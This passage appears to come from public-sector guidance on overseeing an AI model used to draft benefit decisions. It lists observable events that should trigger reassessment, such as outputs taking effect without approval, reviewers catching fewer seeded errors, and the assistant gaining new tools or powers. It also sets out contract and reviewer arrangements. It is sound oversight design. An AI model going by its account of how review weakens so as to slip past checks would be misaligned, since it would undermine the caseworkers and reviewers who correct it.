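| More authority | "An output takes effect, or starts an investigation, before a person has approved it." |
| Weaker review | "Reviewers catch fewer than eight in ten of the known errors that the agency adds to their queue." |
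| New users | "Staff without the training in Annex C begin to approve drafts, or another body receives them." |
| New people affected | "The agency uses the assistant for a benefit or a group of claimants that the last test did not include." |
| New access or powers | "The assistant gains a data source or a tool, or can change a record or make a payment." |

A person can observe each event, so nobody has to decide first whether the change is "material". The wording on weaker review is the most useful for gradual changes, because caseworkers can stop reading carefully without any manager deciding they should.

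The agency should reassess which errors now matter, who can still correct them and what an attacker could gain. It can run the assistant on closed claims to measure wrong refusals and wrong grants without affecting anyone. The contract should let the old use continue and forbid the new one until the assessment is finished. The agency might then approve part of the new use, such as letting the assistant grant simple claims up to a fixed sum while caseworkers decide every refusal.

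The agency causes most of these changes itself, and the managers who want the new use have the least reason to report it. The contract should let the independent reviewer who judges the safety argument decide whether to approve a new use, and require the integrator to report any unlisted use it notices to the reviewer. The integrator may notice a new data connection because it has to build the connection, but it may never learn that a manager has started sending drafts to the fraud team. The agency therefore also needs an internal rule that the fraud team must refuse a draft from the assistant unless the reviewer has approved that use.
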